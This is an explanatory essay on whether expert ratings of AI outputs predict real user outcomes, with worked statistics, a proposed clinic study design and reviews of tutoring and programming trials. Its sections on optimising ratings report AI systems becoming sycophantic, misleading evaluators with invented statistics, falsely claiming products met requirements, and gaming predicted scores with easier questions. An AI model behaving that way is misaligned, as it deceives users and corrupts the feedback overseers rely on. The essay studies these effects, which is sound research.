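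But the blind spot cannot be the main reason ratings fail to predict performance. If it were, lay readers' ratings should predict comprehension well, because lay readers have the same gaps in their knowledge as the people the text is for. However, the lay readers in Guo and colleagues' study gave the summaries similar ratings even though they understood some better than others. Novices were also no better than advertising professionals at picking the more memorable advert. A further test would be to have specialists, teachers of beginners and beginners rate the same texts. If the specialists' ratings predicted comprehension as well as the teachers' did, that would be more evidence against the blind spot as the main reason.

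### Smooth text and the feeling of understanding

People often judge whether they have understood a text by how easy it was to read. A text with familiar words and tidy sentences is easy to read, but it can still leave out a vital step. Language models write smooth prose about almost anything, even when they are wrong.

In Guidroz and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier, simplified texts on biology and literature made readers more confident, with no sign that they answered more questions correctly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2023 studies as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive or long.

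This evidence mostly concerns lay readers. Experts can check a fluent statement against what they know, so they are less likely to accept a false one. Their knowledge helps less when they rate clarity, because they find almost any competent text about their own subject easy to read.

None of these studies changed only how smoothly a text reads. A researcher could do so by keeping every fact in a leaflet and making the sentences clumsier. If ratings and comprehension fell by similar amounts, ease of reading would be a fair guide to comprehension. Guidroz and colleagues' results for medical papers give some support to this, since simplifying the text raised both confidence and accuracy.

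### Difficulty that helps and help that hinders

Material can also be so easy that people learn little from it. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that slow learners down and cause more mistakes during practice but improve what they can do later. Examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. Under the *challenge point framework*, which Mark Guadagnoli and Timothy Lee proposed in 2004 for physical skills, the best level of difficulty depends on the learner. Dancers learn little from steps they have already mastered, or from their mistakes in a sequence so hard for them that they lose track of it.

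If so, no single rating of an exercise can be right for everyone. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a trial in a five-month Python course for high school students in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot tutor and the same bank of practice problems, which teaching assistants had checked. For a random half of the students, software chose each new problem's difficulty from four levels, based on the student's attempts so far and whether they asked the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

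Among the 770 students analyzed, those whose problems were chosen by the software scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on average in a written exam without AI. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. An expert who rated the problems one at a time could not have predicted the difference, because it came from which student got which problem, and when. Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that students gained because they were more engaged; the trial does not show that harder problems are better.

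Desirable difficulties are as much a problem for user results as for expert ratings. A teacher who knows the research may prefer the harder exercise, but students will solve more problems in the session with the easier one, as they did when tutors revealed answers. Some difficulties are not desirable, however. The terse compiler messages in Santos and Becker's study slowed students down without any sign of teaching them more, and the clinic has no reason to make its patients struggle. A delayed test without the aid would show whether the difficulty in a given lesson helped. If students who had the smoother version do at least as well on that test, the difficulty was not helping.

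Help that suits beginners can also hinder people with more skill, an effect called *expertise reversal*. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned better when each line came with a modern English version and an explanation. The original text alone worked better for Shakespeare experts, likely because it spared them the effort of reading explanations they did not need.

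An expert who judges a text by her own experience of reading it will therefore tend to mark down explanations that a novice needs. The eLearning Coach, a website about course design, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of expertise reversal that covered 60 experiments with 5,924 participants. The effect was robust, but giving help to novices made more difference than withholding it from experts. A clinic that doesn't know how much its patients know should therefore explain too much rather than too little. But in one of Murphy Odo's studies, simplified text helped second-language readers above a certain level of proficiency, which is roughly the opposite of what expertise reversal predicts.

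### Judging an output that nobody has used

A rater normally sees only the finished text, and much can go wrong between the text and the user's result, as it did in the Oxford study. Some people never get a useful output. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 studies of AI tutors, cites research by Oreopoulos and Low in which long-term access to Khanmigo did not automatically lead students to have real tutoring conversations. A school cannot learn from teachers' ratings of Khanmigo's replies, however high, how many of its students will ask Khanmigo for help.

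If this explanation is right, ratings should predict results better when raters see more of how the output is used. The LearnLM tutors, who could see students' replies, and the raters of gastric bypass videos fit this pattern. Favazza and colleagues' raters do not, because they also watched operations but their scores showed no link with results. The explanation would be much weaker if experts who read whole conversations with patients predicted the patients' decisions no better than experts who read only the chatbot's replies.

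### Points for things the user does not need

Experts may also reward qualities that make no difference to the outcome, as the choreographers perhaps did when they scored the style of dances. This can weaken a rating considerably even if every judgement is correct. Suppose a rubric has ten unrelated criteria that vary equally, and only two of them affect patients' results. If those two matter equally and nothing else does, the correlation between the total score and the results is

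r = √(2 ÷ 10) = 0.45.

Under the bivariate normal model, the higher-scoring of two leaflets would then have the better result only 65% of the time, while adding up only the two relevant criteria would always identify the better leaflet. Scores on real criteria tend to rise and fall together, which makes the problem less severe.

Which qualities are unnecessary depends on what the researchers measure. Style does not help a novice copy a short sequence, but it matters to someone who wants to learn hip-hop. The Berkeley data are some evidence against this explanation. For each teaching criterion Niousha and colleagues could test, messages that met it had higher average use than messages that did not. But almost every message had a suitable tone and sounded natural, so those criteria raised scores without separating good messages from bad.

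### How optimising a rating exploits its errors

All of these errors become more serious when someone uses the ratings to select or train the system. In the simplest case, a clinic asks for several drafts and publishes the top-rated one. A draft can get a high rating because it is good or because the raters overestimated it, and both usually contribute to the top rating.

Suppose a rating is the draft's true quality plus an unrelated error, and the correlation between ratings and quality is 0.5. On average, quality then accounts for a quarter of the top-rated draft's lead in rating over a typical draft (0.5² = 0.25), and error accounts for the rest. The clinic still gains from choosing the top-rated draft, but much less than it would expect from the ratings.

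The clinic can lose when raters consistently like something harmful. Imagine that a fifth of the drafts falsely reassure patients and that the nurses find them pleasant to read. The chance that a draft has this flaw rises steadily with its place in the ranking, from zero for the lowest-rated drafts to 40% for the highest-rated. If the clinic publishes the top-rated of N drafts, the chance that it publishes a flawed one is

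40% × N ÷ (N + 1).

The risk is 20% with one draft, 27% with two and 36% with ten. If the nurses disliked false reassurance and the pattern were reversed, choosing from ten drafts would cut the risk to less than 4%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule:

change in how common the flaw is = N × Cov(flaw, rank^(N−1)).

"Flaw" is 1 for a flawed draft and 0 otherwise, and rank runs from 0 for the lowest-rated drafts to 1 for the highest. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. As N grows, only drafts near the top of the ranking affect the result, so a flaw that raters usually dislike can still become more common if it is frequent among the few drafts they rate highest.

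Developers of chatbots go further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

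old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. If a chatbot gives a flawed reply 20% of the time and the reward model scores those replies one point higher than the rest, training with β = 1 raises the share to 40%, and β = 2 raises it to 65%. If the chatbot had given the flawed reply only once in a thousand times, the share would still be below 1% at β = 2. Training of this kind amplifies tendencies that are already there.

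Shapira and colleagues applied this to *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply, and had a model write 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers selected the top-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, the model agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the others.

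Training a model to earn higher ratings therefore harms users where raters mistakenly prefer harmful features, and helps them elsewhere. Evidence that ratings and users' results kept rising together during training, even for flaws that raters are known to like, would count against this explanation. Reward models also usually learn from paid annotators or ordinary users, whereas an expert who knows the right answer should be less inclined to reward agreement with a wrong one. She might still reward thoroughness in a leaflet that is already too long.

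### Did training on approval mislead people?

Wen and colleagues' 2024 study became the standard example of this problem. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program. The training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed the share that were correct.

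Wrong outputs also became more convincing. Evaluators approved 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it. On the reading task, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. Wen and colleagues describe answers that supported a false conclusion with invented statistics, and faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

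These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit, which may account for much of the effect. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. However, they do not dispute that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

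An experiment on shopping advice provides better evidence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a small language model to advise customers. One learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. A larger language model played the customers and raters during training.

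The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. The shoppers needed a product that met a requirement but could not see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision: −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

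| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers' first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although the one trained on ratings given before the outcome led people to considerably worse decisions. It had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they did not. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between first ratings and decision quality for that chatbot, but they did find one for the other. Training on a rating can therefore remove its correlation with results.

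*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, but in a shopping test the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

The raters in these experiments lacked the information they needed to spot the false claims, which a shop assistant with the product table would have noticed at once. The results are therefore strong evidence against optimising for customers' first impressions, but much weaker evidence against using well-informed experts.

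### Training tutors on students' results

One remedy is to train on results instead of ratings. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, although no real students took part. They had several sources write the tutor's next message at thousands of points in maths tutoring dialogues. For each message, a program that predicts students' answers estimated the chance that the student would reply correctly, and GPT-4o scored the message against a teaching rubric. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, to prefer messages with a high average of the two scores.

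| Source of the tutor's messages | Predicted chance of a correct reply | GPT-4o's rubric score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| People playing the tutor | 45% | 6.97 |
| Llama trained to imitate those people | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama trained to imitate GPT-4o | 47% | 8.93 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama trained on both scores | 65% | 9.37 |

Predicted success and rubric scores measure different things. The Llama models that imitated people and GPT-4o had the same predicted success, but their rubric scores differed by more than four points. Training on both scores raised predicted success to 65% while barely lowering the rubric score.

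Training can also exploit errors in a predicted result. A tutoring model can most easily get a correct reply by asking an easier question. In one dialogue, a student was calculating the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o's message explained the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The trained model asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct reply was 59% for GPT-4o's question and 84% for the trained model's, but a student could answer the second without understanding profit. Scarlatos and colleagues see such questions as manageable steps and note that most of the model's questions ask for more than simple arithmetic. Only a test of what students learn could show whether these easier questions help.

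Two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. Their rankings barely agreed (rank correlation of 0.06), so their opinions could not show which messages were more likely to work.

Gains in simulation may not carry over to real students. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that chooses its instructions to suit the subject. In simulation, it scored 0.694, against 0.647 and 0.640 for two simpler versions. With 359 high school students, it shortened the longer conversations by about three turns without lowering teaching quality, but they found no significant gain in learning. Chung and colleagues' trial in Taipei is more convincing because students took an exam without AI.

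Such trials are still rare. Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues reviewed, 76 had at least evidence of teaching quality, ten measured learning in real students, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention.

### The update that users liked and testers doubted

User data can also favour harmful behaviour that experts notice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

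The problem came partly from training, in which OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI had run automated evaluations and tried the model on a small number of users. The results looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

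Some accounts overstate the episode as a victory of expert judgement over user results. The user data were ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so they measured what people liked. Nobody had measured whether users made better decisions or felt better a week later. The testers had not identified sycophancy, and some were mainly worried about tone and style. They were model designers with no stated expertise in mental health.

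It is also a single case, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all updates, being right about this one means little. Still, the testers noticed something that the company's other checks missed, and they did so by using the model themselves, which is closer to what users do than scoring single replies.

### Errors that tests on users miss

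Expert review has its clearest advantage when the content is wrong. Suppose the clinic's leaflet tells patients to call only if the first number is above 220, which is dangerously high. If a researcher bases a comprehension question on the leaflet, such as "When should you call us?", patients who answer "above 220" get full marks for understanding the leaflet, although a nurse would reject it on first reading.

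Omissions are just as hard to find this way, because people rarely notice missing advice. Reimann and colleagues used AI to shorten clinic reports. Older adults preferred the AI versions, but the two professionals rated the doctors' versions as more complete.

A small trial can easily miss a rare danger. If an instruction is unsafe for one patient in 200 because of a drug they take, a trial with 60 patients has a 26% chance of including any such patient (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). If it does include one, that patient's bad result will hardly change the average. A pharmacist reading the instruction could recognise the danger without any trial data.

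Experts also miss errors, particularly when they are short of time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, all experienced in Python, approved nearly three in ten of the wrong programs they checked, even before the model went through the disputed training.

### Is a high rating necessary or sufficient?

A high rating does not guarantee good results. GPT-4's explanations of programming errors were accurate, but for most of the programs they did not make students significantly faster. The AI-written research ideas lost their lead once people tried them.

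Good results don't require a high rating either. The clinic's leaflet could lose points for having no chart, and every patient could still use it to take a correct reading. In the dance study, novices seemed to do better with the program that choreographers rated lower for style and naturalness, though that evidence is weak.

An expert's specific objection, such as that a dose is wrong, is different. A leaflet with a wrong dose might still help most readers and produce good average results, but a clinic should not publish a text with a serious error. An expert's judgment that a leaflet has no such errors is usually the best evidence a clinic can get on this point before patients see it. A high total score is a poor substitute, because on a rubric like PEMAT several minor strengths can offset one serious fault.

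Giving experts a veto has drawbacks. The tutors who supervised LearnLM changed or replaced about a quarter of its messages, and nobody knows whether students would have done worse with the originals. An objection that someone can check, for instance against a medical guideline, deserves more weight than one based on taste. Vague unease like that of OpenAI's testers falls somewhere in between. It may not justify stopping a release, but it is a good reason to look for the cause. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

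## How to design a study that tests both

To find out whether its nurses' ratings predict how well patients perform, the clinic has to give patients the same texts that the nurses rated. Suppose it wants explanations of ten home-care tasks, such as measuring blood pressure, using an inhaler and changing a dressing. Four AI systems each write one explanation of every task, for a total of 40, so that no system gets easier topics than another.

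### The explanations and the nurses

If all 40 explanations are about equally good, users will perform about equally well with each, and the study can't show whether ratings predict performance. The clinic can widen the range by including explanations from an older model, or from a model given only a one-line request. It shouldn't include gibberish. Anyone can tell gibberish from a decent explanation, so a few such texts would produce a high correlation that is irrelevant to the choices the clinic faces.

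A pharmacist checks all 40 for dangerous errors. The faulty ones stay in the study because removing them would narrow the range again. The patients therefore work on invented cases and get correct information before they leave.

Before any patient results exist, ten nurses read the explanations in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. Five of them rate how good each explanation is for someone who has never done the task, and the clinic averages their ratings to reduce noise. The other five forecast how well patients will do.

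### The patients

The clinic recruits 400 patients. Each patient reads four randomly assigned explanations, one from each system and each for a different task. That gives 1,600 readings, or 40 per explanation.

The patient answers five questions about what to do in invented cases, such as a blood pressure reading of 172 over 95, and can refer to the explanation while answering. Someone who has not seen the explanations writes the questions. The patient also rates their workload on the NASA-TLX, and their self-efficacy before and after reading. A week later, everyone answers five new questions about each task without the explanations. The clinic should report how many people return for each explanation, because those who found an explanation useless may be the least likely to come back.

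### Fixing the prediction in advance

Before the first patient arrives, the clinic writes down which rating should predict which outcome, and how strongly. It might predict that an explanation rated one standard deviation higher will lead to five percentage points more correct answers a week later. It should also decide what result would count as failure, such as one that rules out a gain of more than two points.

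Without such a commitment, researchers can easily find a link somewhere. The dance study's three expert scales and four outcomes make 12 possible pairs. If none of 12 independent pairs were related, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level.

### The analysis model

The clinic can analyse the results with a model of this form:

result = task + a × (rating − system's average rating) + b × (system's average rating) + patient + explanation + system + noise.

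| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Task | Some tasks are harder than others |
| a | How much better patients do with an explanation rated one unit higher than others from the same system |
| b | How much better patients do with a system whose average rating is one unit higher |
| Patient | Some people do better whatever they read |
| Explanation | How far an explanation does better or worse than its rating suggests |
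| System | The same for a whole system |
| Noise | Everything else, such as a lucky guess |

The coefficient a measures how well ratings predict performance at the output level, and b measures this at the system level. The explanation term measures how much performance varies between explanations that the nurses rated the same. If a is 4 points and explanations with the same rating typically differ by 8, the ratings are useful but leave out more than they capture.

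The clinic runs the same model for workload and self-efficacy, with separate predictions. A rating could predict confidence well and performance badly.

### Why more patients do not solve the problem

The clinic has 1,600 sets of answers but only 40 ratings to test. The uncertainty in a is roughly

standard error = √[(τ² + σ²/n) ÷ J],

where J is the number of explanations and n the number of patients who read each one. τ is the typical difference between equally rated explanations, and σ is the noise in one patient's result. The formula measures ratings in standard deviations. As n grows, σ²/n disappears, but τ² stays.

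With τ at 10 percentage points and σ at 30, the margins of error are:

| Explanations | Patients per explanation | Total readings | 95% margin of error for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | ±3.4 points |
| 40 | 400 | 16,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±3.1 points |
| 160 | 10 | 1,600 | ±2.1 points |
| 160 | 40 | 6,400 | ±1.7 points |

Using four times as many explanations narrows the margins of error a great deal without adding patients, while recruiting ten times as many patients barely narrows them. Adjusting for task and system widens all these margins by about a fifth, so the planned study could only just detect the predicted five-point effect.

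Leaving the explanation term out of the model hides this limit, because the model then treats all 1,600 readings as separate tests of the ratings and gives a margin of about ±1.5 points instead of ±3.4.

Four systems are far too few to estimate b. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so ratings with no predictive value would still match the correct order by chance in about one study in 24. A correlation across four systems has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, but with 20 systems it only has to exceed 0.44. The clinic could easily create more systems by giving each model several sets of instructions, but versions of the same model resemble each other, so each adds less information than a separate model would.

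### Separate studies of the same systems

Many developers find it easier to run one study with experts and another with users. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did this for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. In one study, 2,383 students took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took another test. In the other, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of lesson plans and practice problems that different AI systems had written for the same student.

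Two features of the student study by Northcutt and colleagues are worth copying. It included a group that watched unrelated videos, and AI-tutored students gained 6.15 percentage points more than this group, which shows that the tutoring itself worked. The study also tested for equivalence properly, treating differences within 4.09 points as negligible. The difference between AI and human tutors was −0.58 points, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to 1.03, which is entirely within that margin.

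Experts' preferences did predict one student behaviour, in that students in the maths sessions tended to dispute fewer answers from systems whose practice problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.71). However, a disputed answer may still have been right.

A design like this can mislead because the experts compared written plans and problems, while the students spent an hour in conversation. If the two sets of results disagree, the experts may be poor judges, or a good plan may not make a good conversation. The design also only supports comparisons between systems. *StudentBench* tested 13 AI tutors, and a correlation across 13 has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant, however many students take part.

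### The same people as raters and users

An even cheaper design has one group read each text, rate it and take the test. Unless the users are experts, their ratings measure perceived quality, not expert judgment. As in the studies of plain-language summaries, a reader's attention or difficulty with the questions can also affect both the rating and the test score. Collecting the ratings before the test only partly solves this, because people who have to rate a text may read it more carefully than they normally would.

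The clinic can avoid most of this by randomly splitting the group in half. One half rates the explanations and the other half takes the test. The clinic then compares the average rating and the average test score for each explanation.

### Logs from deployed products

A product that people already use produces far more data than any trial, but its users choose when to use it and for what. To test whether usage logs could replace trials, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code, a programming tool. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and its estimates implied that the tool made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound and thinks the real gain was substantially lower. One reason to expect this is that people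 give the tool jobs it is good at, including some they would never have done by hand.

Measures taken from logs can also change because different people are using the product, even if the product stays the same. At Khan Academy, Udeshi and colleagues saw their main measures improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because the students who practise in the holidays are more motivated. If they had released a new tutor in the last week of November and compared its results with the previous week's, it would have looked like a success even if it was no better than the old one.

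Random assignment within the product, which Khan Academy uses, removes both problems. But the measurements can still be poor. For example, Khan Academy's LLM judge misses 41% of mathematical errors.

### Asking experts to forecast the result

For each explanation, the five nurses who make forecasts estimate how many of 100 patients will choose the right action a week later. This requires them to think about patients, which a nurse can avoid when rating a text's completeness. The forecasts are in the same units as the results, so the clinic can check both whether a nurse ranks the explanations correctly and whether she overestimates how well they all work. Because the nurses are randomly assigned to rate or forecast, the clinic can see which method predicts better.

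Evidence from other fields does not guarantee that forecasts will do better. Campaign professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages would persuade people, though experts did better than laypeople with messages about masks. Udeshi and colleagues report that the intuition of Khan Academy's developers, who know their product well, often does not match the outcome.

### The METR trial

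The best-known failure of such forecasts was in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

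| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% shorter |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The economists and machine-learning experts knew the design of the study and had a weak financial incentive to be accurate. They forecast a ratio of completion times, and most could earn $50 × (1 − error²), so someone whose forecast was off by 0.5 would still earn $37.50.

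The programmers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times. Similarly, a nurse might know that inhalers confuse patients more than dressings do, but not know which explanation of inhalers will help.

Nobody in the trial rated AI outputs in advance, so it is evidence about forecasts of AI's usefulness, not about expert ratings. The programmers did judge the AI's code as they worked, and accepted less than 44% of it. They may have judged each piece of code correctly and still overlooked how much time they spent prompting, waiting and checking. A rating of a finished output also leaves out that time.

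A single trial also can't settle how AI affects programmers in general, because repeated trials of the same thing usually give different results. A later reanalysis that allows for this, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, puts the probability that the average effect was a slowdown at between 66% and 79%.

### What the follow-up changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but the estimates now suggest a speed-up.

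METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Some participants worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made the recorded times less reliable.

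The follow-up makes the first trial out of date as evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers, but it does not show that the forecasters were right about the tools of early 2025. Their forecasts may still have contained some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

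Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but are open to the bias that the first trial found. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier result.

In METR's latest design, everyone uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Fewer people have a reason to refuse to take part, since nobody has to work without AI. But the pilot has only one task, and adding participants wouldn't show whether the result holds for others.

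### Language models that predict test scores

Expert forecasts are cheaper than a trial, and forecasts by a language model cost almost nothing. In *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a description of a student's skills, a maths worksheet and a test question, and asked for the probability that the student would answer correctly. They averaged these probabilities over all the questions to predict the student's test score.

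GPT-3.5's predictions for 120 invented students reproduced two known findings, including expertise reversal. A second model then wrote new worksheets to raise the predicted scores. Teachers' preferences between worksheets agreed with the predictions significantly more often than chance, though teachers sometimes saw no difference between worksheets for which GPT-3.5 predicted different scores.

No students used the worksheets, so the study shows that the model and the teachers agreed, but not whether either was right. GPT-3.5's training data may also have included descriptions of expertise reversal, and predicting the result of a new worksheet is harder than reproducing a known finding.

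Later checks give reason for caution. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), the models' accuracy varied widely and was close to zero for 18% of the conclusions. The clinic would not know whether its own question was one of these. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), an LLM judge gave several sets of learning activities nearly the same scores, often close to the maximum, and distinguished between them less well than expert teachers did.

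### Simulated users

A model can also play the student instead of predicting a score. He-Yueya and colleagues tried this first but gave up because, after a lesson, the simulated student often stopped simulating ignorance and answered perfectly. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real maths tutoring dialogues and found that models instructed to act as students still did poorly. Models trained on real dialogues did much better but had clear limits.

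Simulated customers have a similar weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely showed frustration or left things unclear, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

This bias varies, which makes it harder to correct than a constant one. In tests with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A clinic that used them to choose its leaflets could end up with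 leaflets that suit some patients much less than others.

Models are not much better at imitating learners' opinions. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' predictions with real learners' ratings of feedback on biology questions. Information about each learner helped the models predict individual ratings, but more often than not it did not improve their agreement with the group as a whole. A developer choosing between two kinds of feedback would need that group-level agreement.

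These checks mostly concern behaviour and opinions. Adak and colleagues point out that a simulated student can sound realistic and still react unrealistically to a change in teaching. To test for that, researchers have to make the same change with real students. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) sets out the conditions under which simulated results could replace human ones, and it also starts from an experiment that has both kinds of results.

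Models can still make a trial more precise. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model predicted which of two students would do better in an algebra exam, and its predictions added information beyond the students' earlier test scores. The clinic could also use simulated patients to find confusing passages before real patients take part.

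### When expert review is enough

Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on how much better the clinic would choose with one. Suppose it has two explanations, and past studies suggest a correlation of r between ratings and results. Under the bivariate normal model, a trial that always identified the better explanation would improve on the nurses' choice by an average of

gain = 0.56 × (1 − r) × σ(results),

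where σ(results) is the standard deviation of results between explanations. The table assumes that this is 10 percentage points, that 10,000 patients will use the explanation, and that the trial costs £40,000.

| Past correlation | Extra patients who act correctly | Cost of the trial for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 451 | £89 |
| 0.5 | 282 | £142 |
| 0.9 | 56 | £709 |

Real trials sometimes give wrong results, so the true gains would be smaller. Even so, £142 is cheap if a wrong decision could leave a stroke untreated, but far too much if it means that someone arrives at the clinic without a form.

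The difficulty is that r is usually unknown. A correlation from one task, group of readers or generation of AI systems may not hold for another, which is why novelty matters as much as the stakes. Whatever else it does, the clinic should have an expert check for dangerous errors. After that, it could follow this rule:

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap, and users would soon notice them | Rely on expert review |
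| A professional will edit the text before anyone else uses it | Rely on expert review |
| Mistakes are serious, but ratings have predicted results for similar tasks, readers and systems | Rely on expert review, and test a sample on users from time to time |
| Mistakes are serious, and the task, readers or kind of system is new | Run a user trial before release |
| Mistakes are serious, and ratings have predicted results poorly | Run a user trial before release |

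The second row covers tools such as the one in *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which drafts university courses. The researchers measured quality ratings and how much work lecturers had to do on the drafts, but not student results. That is the right test for a lecturer who wants a first draft. It would not be enough for a university that planned to give the drafts straight to students.

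A clinic that can't afford a trial can still watch ten patients use the explanation. If a passage confuses 30% of readers, there is a 97% chance that it will confuse at least one of the ten. Ten patients are too few to show which of two good explanations is better, but watching them would probably have revealed that the blood-pressure leaflet never explains which reading is high.
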